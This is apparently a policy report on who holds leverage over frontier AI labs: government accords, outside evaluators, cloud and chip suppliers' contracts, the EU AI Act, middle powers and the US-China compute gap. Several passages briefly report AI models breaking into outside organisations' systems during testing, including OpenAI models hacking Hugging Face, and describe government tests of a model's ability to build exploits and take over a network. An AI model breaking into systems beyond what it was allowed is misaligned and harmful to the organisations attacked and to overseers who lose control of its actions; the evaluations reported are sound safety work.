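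Successive drafts of the accord would be better evidence. If they showed that officials had asked for penalties and dropped them after a company objected, the first explanation would be much stronger. A fall in AI investment would also help distinguish the explanations. If the government then became stricter, its dependence on that investment had probably been holding it back. If it stayed lenient, it was more likely acting on conviction.

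### Access for outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access than the accord calls for, which gives some idea of what labs concede voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

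OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These concessions were partly prompted by the accord, which had called for outside evaluators a few weeks earlier, and by pressure on both companies over their models' break-ins. But the accord's four points do not require anyone to admit evaluators as if they were staff, or to let them publish. The two labs gave up some of their advantage in knowledge, which is one source of their power over governments.

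But the labs kept control of the arrangement. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside a bank on behalf of its regulator. However, METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot send its examiners away. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish a harsh report, even if it is allowed to. The right to redact also matters most when outsiders most need the details, because a serious security weakness is both important to the public and legitimately confidential. Labs seem more willing to accept inspection than to give up control, since both agreements cover what evaluators may see and publish but give them no power to hold back a release.

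### Dependence, coalition or mutual need

Scholars and analysts disagree about the nature of the relationship between governments and AI companies. In the dependence account, which follows Lindblom's tradition, the state holds back because it needs what the companies provide. This fits Trump's remarks about data centres and growth. It is harder to reconcile with the events of February and June, when the government attacked one of the country's most important labs and did itself some harm in the process.

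A coalition account treats officials and executives as allies who want much the same things, so neither has to force the other. Srivastava and Bullock's observation that states are racing to secure AI as a national asset fits this account. So does the launch of America.gov, a government chatbot that Trump unveiled on the morning of the accord, with Google, SpaceX and Meta among the event's sponsors. On this account, the people who lose are those outside the coalition, such as residents who oppose a data centre. It also explains why Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the administration, fared so much worse than its competitors in the spring. It explains less well why Anthropic was then included in September, or why officials went on to press all the signatories for dates.

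Culpepper's idea of mutual dependence fits all of these events. The government can stop a lab's sales, and the lab has models, investment and knowledge that the government wants, so the result varies with the issue. However, the idea can fit almost any outcome after the fact, so to be useful it has to predict who will give way. Anthropic's two disputes are consistent with it, since the company gave in only where it had no alternative, but two disputes involving one company are a small sample.

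The task force may soon provide another case. It adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability. If the task force recommends binding rules in February while AI investment is still strong, and Trump adopts them, that would show that dependence on this investment was not enough to prevent them.

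## What chip makers and cloud owners can demand of labs

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A cloud owner could refuse to serve either lab until that lab met a safety standard, but it would have much less leverage over Google's and Meta's labs, which mainly use their parent companies' data centres.

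### One lab's contracts

Anthropic has had to disclose its supply contracts in unusual detail because it is preparing to go public. As of its amended filing of 2 November 2026, it had committed about $895 billion to compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms with its three main cloud suppliers. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the terms with SpaceX, which also owns a competing lab.

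| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Terms for spending less or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall, and can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to put right |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaches the contract, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
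| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, after January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year, averaged over the length of the contracts. SpaceX will charge about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once it has delivered everything. SpaceX, the supplier that can leave most easily, may therefore receive more from Anthropic than the other three's combined minimums. Its share of Anthropic's computing power is probably smaller than its share of the spending, because Anthropic says it pays significantly more for compute on short-term commitments.

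Anthropic has warned investors that the three cloud companies supplying it also compete with it, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). They could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from how it uses their data centres. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models. Amazon values its holding at $238.7 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding it Up*, 2026), more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with Amazon.

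These investments give the suppliers little formal control. Amazon may own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google 14.99%, and their shares carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust with no financial interest in the company will elect most of the board, and that the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. To get Anthropic to adopt a safety standard, a supplier would have to use a contract or persuasion.

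The contracts also affect safety without anyone making a demand. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must keep paying for compute, while its own customers can leave at any time. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. With $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, it could afford to delay a model for some months, but a long pause would leave it paying for chips that earned less than planned. The suppliers have therefore made caution more expensive, which is close to structural power in Strange's sense.

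### What a supplier can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the idea that cloud owners could enforce AI safety rules. Governments similarly require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board, and require banks to look for money laundering. Under the proposal, a cloud owner would protect models from theft, keep records of compute use, check what its customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. How well it could do this depends on what it can observe.

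A cloud owner can put safety rules in its terms of use, for example by requiring a lab to test each model for dangerous abilities before release. However, the owner mostly sees billing records and technical data on how its hardware is running. Heim and colleagues conclude that without direct access to the lab's code and data, the owner cannot tell what data the lab trained on or whether it ran a particular test. They hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let a lab prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until then, the owner has to rely on what the lab reports.

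Cloud owners can use identity checks to find out who is renting their chips, which can expose a front company. But Amazon already knows who Anthropic is, and it can't judge from that how safe Anthropic's next model will be.

Reports of very large training runs are more promising, because a supplier can measure a run's size:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

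An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them run at 40% of that speed for 29 days, they perform about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report. The cloud owner knows from its billing records how many chips a lab used and for how long, and Heim and colleagues think it could probably use the pattern of hardware use to tell training from answering users. A lab might still evade the reporting requirement by doing successive stages of training with different suppliers, each of which would see a smaller run. The number of operations is also a poor measure of what the finished model can do.

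Suppliers can also attach conditions to deliveries, and Anthropic's suppliers already do so for commercial purposes. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that AMD's chip deal depends on agreed prices and financing, and that $34.9 billion of a deal with the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. A supplier could similarly deliver the next block of capacity only after an outside auditor had approved the lab's safety controls. A chip maker sees little beyond the order and its destination, but the auditor would examine the model, and the supplier would need to see only the report. The companies in the White House Accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, so suitable reports may soon exist.

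Suspending a lab's account is the fastest measure a cloud owner can take, but also the least selective. The owner cannot pick out one dangerous use among millions of harmless ones, so suspension would also cut off the lab's ordinary customers.

A cloud owner's demands on a lab work less well when the same company owns both. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover companies' internal use of their own compute, so that a company could not avoid the rules by not counting itself as a customer. Google, for example, would then have to keep records on its own use and, if necessary, cut off its own access.

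### What governments and suppliers have done

The American government has taken up parts of the proposal, but mainly to control foreign access to compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large model useful for cyberattacks (Crowell & Moring, *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*). The rule was still a proposal in March 2025 (AGORA, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). A House bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would order the department to require identity checks.

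Rules for the chip trade have gone further. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule that introduced a customer-vetting form and new reporting duties in the chip supply chain. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden administration's wider framework for AI exports and stopped enforcing it, though the law firm Pillsbury warned that the framework legally remained in effect. Heim and colleagues had recommended making cloud owners report on American labs, but none of these measures would require that.

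There is little public evidence that suppliers have voluntarily set safety conditions on frontier labs. The clearest example is from May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on X that the company could take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg notes that the condition did not appear in the press release and may not be in the contract (*Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm (*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, 2026).

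This is flawed as a safety standard because Anthropic cannot know what it must do to comply, and the person judging it owns a competitor. Later that month Musk gave a commercial reason for possibly wanting the compute back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying that SpaceX might need it "if compute gets super tight".

SpaceX's later behaviour suggests that it cares less about the condition than about the revenue. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from about August. By October they had moved the earliest date for notice to January 2027 and raised the monthly price at full delivery to about two and a half times the June figure. Anthropic had disclosed by the end of September that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, yet SpaceX kept supplying it. Musk may not have thought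 these incidents serious enough for the condition to apply.

Amazon had more effect on Anthropic's safeguards without withholding any compute. Its researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the government's June order. Someone has to test a model to find such a weakness, because it would not show up in records of chip use. This suggests that a supplier may contribute more through its technical knowledge, while a government does the enforcing.

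### Why suppliers rarely ask

Cutting off a lab costs its supplier sales, but some suppliers could bear this much more easily than others. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly commitment to each supplier equals about 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 63% for SpaceX. For Nscale, a smaller cloud company, it is about 23 times revenue. In June, when its deal with Anthropic was much smaller, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity because compute was so scarce. It had a reason to say so, since it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic enough to have to publish the contracts.

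Amazon could probably replace the sales it would lose by cutting off Anthropic, but its investment in Anthropic would make doing so expensive. If the loss of compute reduced the value of Amazon's stake by a tenth, Amazon would lose about $24 billion on paper, which is more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon.

Long contracts restrain the supplier as well as the lab. If Amazon withheld capacity to force Anthropic to accept a test not mentioned in their contract, it would risk breaching that contract. A serious breach that Amazon failed to fix would free Anthropic from the rest of its $110 billion commitment. A supplier therefore has the most leverage before it signs. Opportunities to negotiate come more often than the contracts' end dates suggest, because Anthropic keeps needing more compute. It signed its current Google deal in March and amended it through October.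 But a supplier that asks for an audit during these negotiations may lose the order to one that does not.

A cloud owner with its own models would also struggle to convince anyone that its motive was safety. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already looking into partnerships between cloud companies and labs. Cutting off a competitor would attract their attention even if the cloud owner had a good reason.

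*Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2026) describes a business model that helps explain this restraint. Tan and Thelen argue that a handful of dominant technology companies reach so far into the economy that they have become a choke point for it. These companies grew out of online platforms, which owned few physical assets, served consumers and dominated their partners, but their cloud businesses own many physical assets, sell to other companies and collaborate with partners. They also argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence has strengthened the drive for scale. A company that has spent heavily on data centres needs customers to fill them, so although it could stop a lab, it usually profits from helping the lab grow.

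### Whether several suppliers protect a lab

Anthropic has spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. Such software weakens a threat from one cloud owner, but the lab still needs somewhere to move the work.

If SpaceX gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic would lose the first part of its SpaceX capacity by early April and could lose the rest by the end of May. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's other commitments depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing, or can be terminated now or may become terminable later. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027, so some of the capacity meant to replace SpaceX's might arrive too late. Anthropic is also leasing chips, for $125.2 billion over five years, in data centres that partners will run for it, but those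 data centres also take time to open. Cape Fear Advisors think Anthropic would drop SpaceX first once cheaper capacity arrives, so the balance of power between the two could reverse within a year or so.

Having several suppliers also gives a lab little protection against a demand that applies to all of them. The American government has authority over all four companies in the table, and the Pentagon's attempted ban on dealing with Anthropic would have affected at least two of them.

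The protection also weakens safety, because it lets a lab escape a reasonable request for an audit as well as Musk's whims. That is one reason for governments to write the rules and for several countries to adopt them, as Heim and colleagues propose.

### Separating clouds from labs

Anthropic's worry that its suppliers could favour their own models is also the main argument for structural separation, a rule that bars the owner of an essential facility from competing with the companies that depend on it. Congress applied this idea to American railways in 1906 by forbidding them to carry most goods they had produced themselves. In AI, such a rule would force Google to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind, and would force Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX to choose between renting out compute and developing models.

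Separating labs from the companies that own their compute could make enforcement easier. DeepMind would have to rent its compute, so another company would hold records of its largest training runs. A cloud owner with no models of its own could also suspend a dangerous lab without looking as if it wanted to harm a competitor.

If a rule barred cloud owners from building their own models, Google without DeepMind would still want to sell as much compute as possible, and it would depend more on the labs' orders than it does now. Google can currently hold back a model and use the chips for other work, whereas an independent DeepMind might owe rent on them, as Anthropic does. The rule would also have to cover investments, or Amazon could give up its own models and still lose billions on its stake in Anthropic by cutting it off. A milder rule could require cloud owners to treat other labs as well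 as their own. That would answer Anthropic's complaint, but it would help safety only if it also let suppliers refuse service on published safety grounds.

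## What states without frontier compute can demand

Almost all governments deal with AI models that foreign companies trained on chips those governments do not control. They cannot shut a model down the way the US Commerce Department did in June 2026, and they have no compute to withhold. Their bargaining power therefore depends on what else the labs, their suppliers or the United States want from them.

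| States | What they can offer or withhold | What they have mainly obtained |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A large, rich market | Legal duties for foreign developers |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Machines, chips, memory and materials | A part in American-led supply-chain policy |
| Gulf states | Capital, energy and sites | Chips, on American conditions |
| United Kingdom | Testing expertise | Early access to models for testing |
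| Most others | Small markets, some minerals or energy | Very little |

Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer of AI production, so the others choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms, a position Späth calls managed dependency. Späth thinks these states are in a different contest from the two leaders because they can get good enough AI without training frontier models. That is reassuring about economic growth but less so about safety, since an accident with a frontier model, or its misuse, could harm countries that never used it.

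### The European Union's market

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document how the models work, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

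Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would pass that threshold in about three days. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at twice the threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the Commission can add a smaller one it considers dangerous.

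The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's sales continued at their third-quarter rate for a full year, it could be fined up to about $2 billion.

There is already some evidence that access to the EU market produces safety standards. In 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to report on their models to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, to give outside evaluators access. Musk's xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused the whole code, though its chief executive later drafted the White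 House Accord. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas the accord doesn't bind companies that decline to sign it.

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making a separate product for Europe would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Frontier models fit this pattern well because a lab is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe. A test for dangerous abilities that the lab runs to comply with EU rules therefore also covers the model it sells in Brazil.

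A lab can still release a model late in Europe or not at all. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. The EU's demands can therefore cost a lab at most roughly what it earns there, plus what it would lose if European customers moved to a competitor for good. Testing and incident reporting cost much less than that. A lab that paused development could lose its position worldwide, so it would probably give up the European market first.

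The Act also mostly applies once a company offers a model to the public. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by the British researchers Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, argues that regulators who focus on the terms of public release give too little attention to failures like this one.

American pressure also limits what states without frontier compute can demand. In a joint trade statement with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Four days later, Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. Despite its market of 450 million people, the EU therefore risked restrictions on the chips it planned to buy.

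In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Washington's influence on this proposal is hard to judge, because dozens of European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. The proposal did not change the timetable for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models, although those duties fall most heavily on American labs. Culpepper's emphasis on market size therefore predicts the EU's position better than Farrell and Newman's emphasis on hubs, at least for demands that are cheap to meet.

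### Chokepoints without safety demands

The Dutch government could in principle stop ASML from shipping lithography machines until American labs accepted outside audits. The Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese governments do not appear to have tried anything like this.

Threatening to withhold ASML's machines gives the suppliers little leverage, partly because they would start losing long before the labs did. ASML would lose the sale and TSMC the machine, and Nvidia would run short of chips only later. The labs would keep every chip they already had.

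All four governments also depend on the United States for military protection, Taiwan most of all. Washington shares control of the chokepoints because ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in California, and because the United States claims authority under its export law over many foreign machines that contain American technology. The Netherlands and Japan did restrict sales of chipmaking equipment in 2023, but they targeted China and acted after talks with Washington.

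The companies that control the chokepoints don't want stricter AI rules either. ASML was among the companies that asked for the two-year pause in the AI Act, and in September 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, a French developer to which the Act applies. China also accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so the Dutch government, which had already cost the company part of that business, would hesitate to endanger the rest. South Korea has had a safety law for large AI models in force since January 2026, but like the EU's, it depends on access to the domestic market and does not involve the country's memory exports.

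Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* recommends that countries become the best in the world at some part of AI production, so that others are less likely to coerce them. Using a chokepoint for defense is more realistic than using it to force an audit on a foreign lab, but chokepoints did not protect the countries that make the chips and the machines from the June order.

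### Capital, energy and testing expertise

The Gulf states have made political concessions to get compute. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and secured an American framework for a five-gigawatt campus. In return it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Ereli writes that the deals announced on Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025 similarly bundled chips with security guarantees, investment and political alignment. A host with cheap energy could ask for safety reports on the models run in its data centres, but the Gulf governments have used their position to get more chips, and a lab that disliked such a condition could build elsewhere.

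Britain's asset is its knowledge of frontier models, which its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested since 2023, largely through voluntary cooperation with the labs. The labs gain expert testing and some credibility in return. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but the June shutdown still affected British users. Britain has little compute of its own. Isambard-AI, its main public supercomputer, in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

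Canada has gained even less from its expertise. In *Sovereignty by Download*, Rohozinski calls it the cautionary case, with about 10% of the world's top AI research talent but under 2% of global AI venture capital.

Poorer states have fewer options. Ereli cites a United Nations estimate that only about 5% of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones, so losing these markets would do a lab little harm. Ereli supports a proposal for an "AI Gavi", modelled on the alliance that finances vaccines for developing countries, to pay for infrastructure and data. It would give these countries more access to AI but no say over how labs test it.

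### The November 2026 supply-chain pact

On 15 November 2026 the US State Department announced that the United States had signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) summarises it as an agreement to treat protecting these supply chains as a shared endeavour.

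The AI supply-chain security declaration signed by the United States and its allies covers security against theft, disruption and economic pressure. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) reports that the signatories promise to protect sensitive AI technology that would give a hostile actor a considerable military or intelligence advantage. The fullest account, *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026), lists five working groups: policies that promote innovation, AI in key industries, supply-chain cooperation, supply-chain security centres, and the security and resilience of technology. None of the published accounts mentions a duty to test models, audit labs or report incidents. The nearest thing to a safety term is the protection of technology from theft, which could come to include model weights.

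The declaration isn't legally binding and sets no common list of controls. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it also imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later that week, although some EU members worried that Washington's broad wording could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

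In June, 35 countries signed a Pax Silica statement on AI opportunity (The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment", and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the signatories committed to growth over strict AI regulation. They also agreed to expand access to compute and data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Neither promise is enforceable, but together they suggest trading lighter regulation for better access to chips.

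### Remedies after the June order

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote *Sovereign by necessity?* in response to the June order. They note that the government published no criteria, did not at first exempt allies, and left customers with no contractual remedy because the supplier had obeyed the law. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

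Training a national frontier model is unrealistic for most states. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At these rates, a country could reproduce today's best model in two years with about an eighth of the compute, but the leading model would by then cost about twelve times as much to train as today's. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper measures instead.

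States without frontier compute would first negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails. Such guarantees face a commitment problem. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A promise about AI models would be no easier to trust. An unconditional guarantee would also be bad for safety, because it would stop the host state from withdrawing a dangerous model. Published technical criteria, which Mayer Brown also suggested, would allow such withdrawals and let allies check whether Washington applied the criteria consistently.

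Running models locally for a government's sensitive work costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, much less than training them. It also prevents a foreign company from switching the service off. But frontier labs rarely hand over their weights, so the local model will usually be an open-weight one, and it will need imported chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators.

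States can also pool their capacity. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have fewer processors than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has some 550,000. Pooling can give small countries reliable capacity for running and testing models, but it leaves them far behind the labs in training, and they would still buy the chips from American companies. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

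### How good the open-weight hedge is

Of these remedies, only an open-weight model gives a state something no foreign government can take back. Its value depends on how far such models trail the frontier. Cyber abilities are a useful measure of that gap because states want AI to defend their networks.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model tried to turn 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code into working attacks. In another test, the model tried to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

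| Test | GLM-5.2 (earlier open-weight leader) | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for developing attacks | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | – | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed the previous open-weight leader but was still clearly behind the frontier. It took over the simulated network once in ten attempts, which shows that an open-weight model can carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. The network had no active defenders. The evaluators also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models with such attacks.

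The lag between open-weight and closed models has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. These tests came before those of Kimi K3, and AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

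A state that stores good open-weight models has a better outside option, so it can refuse more of what Washington asks. A model some months old is often good enough for routine defensive work, such as reviewing code and sorting security alerts. This hedge against an American cut-off does less for safety, because open-weight releases are the hardest kind to make safe. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover open-weight models too, but an order to withdraw one would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

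Political interference could also weaken the hedge. China could restrict its companies' future models. In July, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta joined a public statement defending open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side in Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights on their own machines and to practise switching to them.

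### Whether middle powers can bargain together

No middle power has everything it needs to set terms for a frontier lab, but several together might. Europe has the market and the lithography machines, East Asia has the chip factories and the memory, the Gulf has the capital, and Britain has the model testers. Just Security takes the International Energy Agency as a model. Industrial countries set it up after the 1973 oil crisis and agreed to hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed. Stored weights and spare chips could serve as reserves for AI, although, unlike oil, a stored model becomes outdated within months.

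Countries have more leverage when they act together, because a lab can ignore a small market. Suppose an audit rule would cost a lab $8 million a year, and the lab earns $3 million a year in each of five countries. If only one country imposed the rule, the lab would withdraw from that country. If all five imposed it together, the lab would accept it, because withdrawing would lose it $15 million a year.

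The coalition's weakness is that its members want the same scarce chips. Suppose the audit is worth 5 to each country, and a place at the front of the queue for chips is worth 2. A country that drops the rule in exchange for that place gets 7, because the other four still have enough weight to secure the audit. If three countries do this, the lab would lose only 6 by leaving the remaining two, and no country gets the audit. The place in the queue is also worth less once three countries share it.

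Washington is well placed to make such offers. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in the initiative, plus the EU and Taiwan. They include most of the obvious members of a middle-power coalition, though not Canada. Bean reports criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, but regards it as the best-placed group of its kind. Members can leave or ignore it with few consequences, so it does not rule out a second coalition, but it gives each of them a separate relationship with the main supplier to protect.

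Belfield proposes using demand for chips to promote safety through a Secure Chips Agreement. Only states whose oversight of frontier AI met international standards could import the most advanced chips, and an international agency would monitor compliance. States that depend on imported chips would gain predictable access and a common set of rules. But exporting states would have to enforce the agreement, and importers would have no equivalent way to punish an exporter that exempted its own labs.

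Competition for chips is less of an obstacle to cooperation on testing, because countries can all use the same test result. If the EU requires a lab to test a model, and AISI or another institute checks the result, other countries can adopt the same requirement at almost no further cost to the lab. Middle powers are therefore more likely to agree on common tests, backed by the European market, than on a joint threat to withhold machines or memory.

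## How the compute gap shapes bargaining between the United States and China

China is the only country besides the United States where many organisations train frontier models. Unlike the middle powers, it can retaliate when Washington withholds chips, because chip makers need its minerals. In autumn 2026 the two governments opened a formal dialogue on AI risks while each was tightening controls on technology the other wanted.

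### The size and direction of the gap

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared it with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened.

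The three working buildings came to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so Colossus 2 would be about eight times as large even at the upper end. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China could still have a lot of compute spread over smaller sites, so chip production is a better guide to the national gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's newest chip is also about seven times slower than Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total compute output is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's.

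The gap in compute that each country can use is narrower, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies have Nvidia chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wang thinks American labs' models are only six to nine months ahead, a much smaller lead than in compute.

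Whether China is catching up depends on the measure. Huawei's chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, the compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte should rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the lithography machines it needs to make denser chips, and Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. They predict that Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

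### Sales, rentals and diversion

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips with a case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to American users, so the limit stops growing once American buyers move to newer chips.

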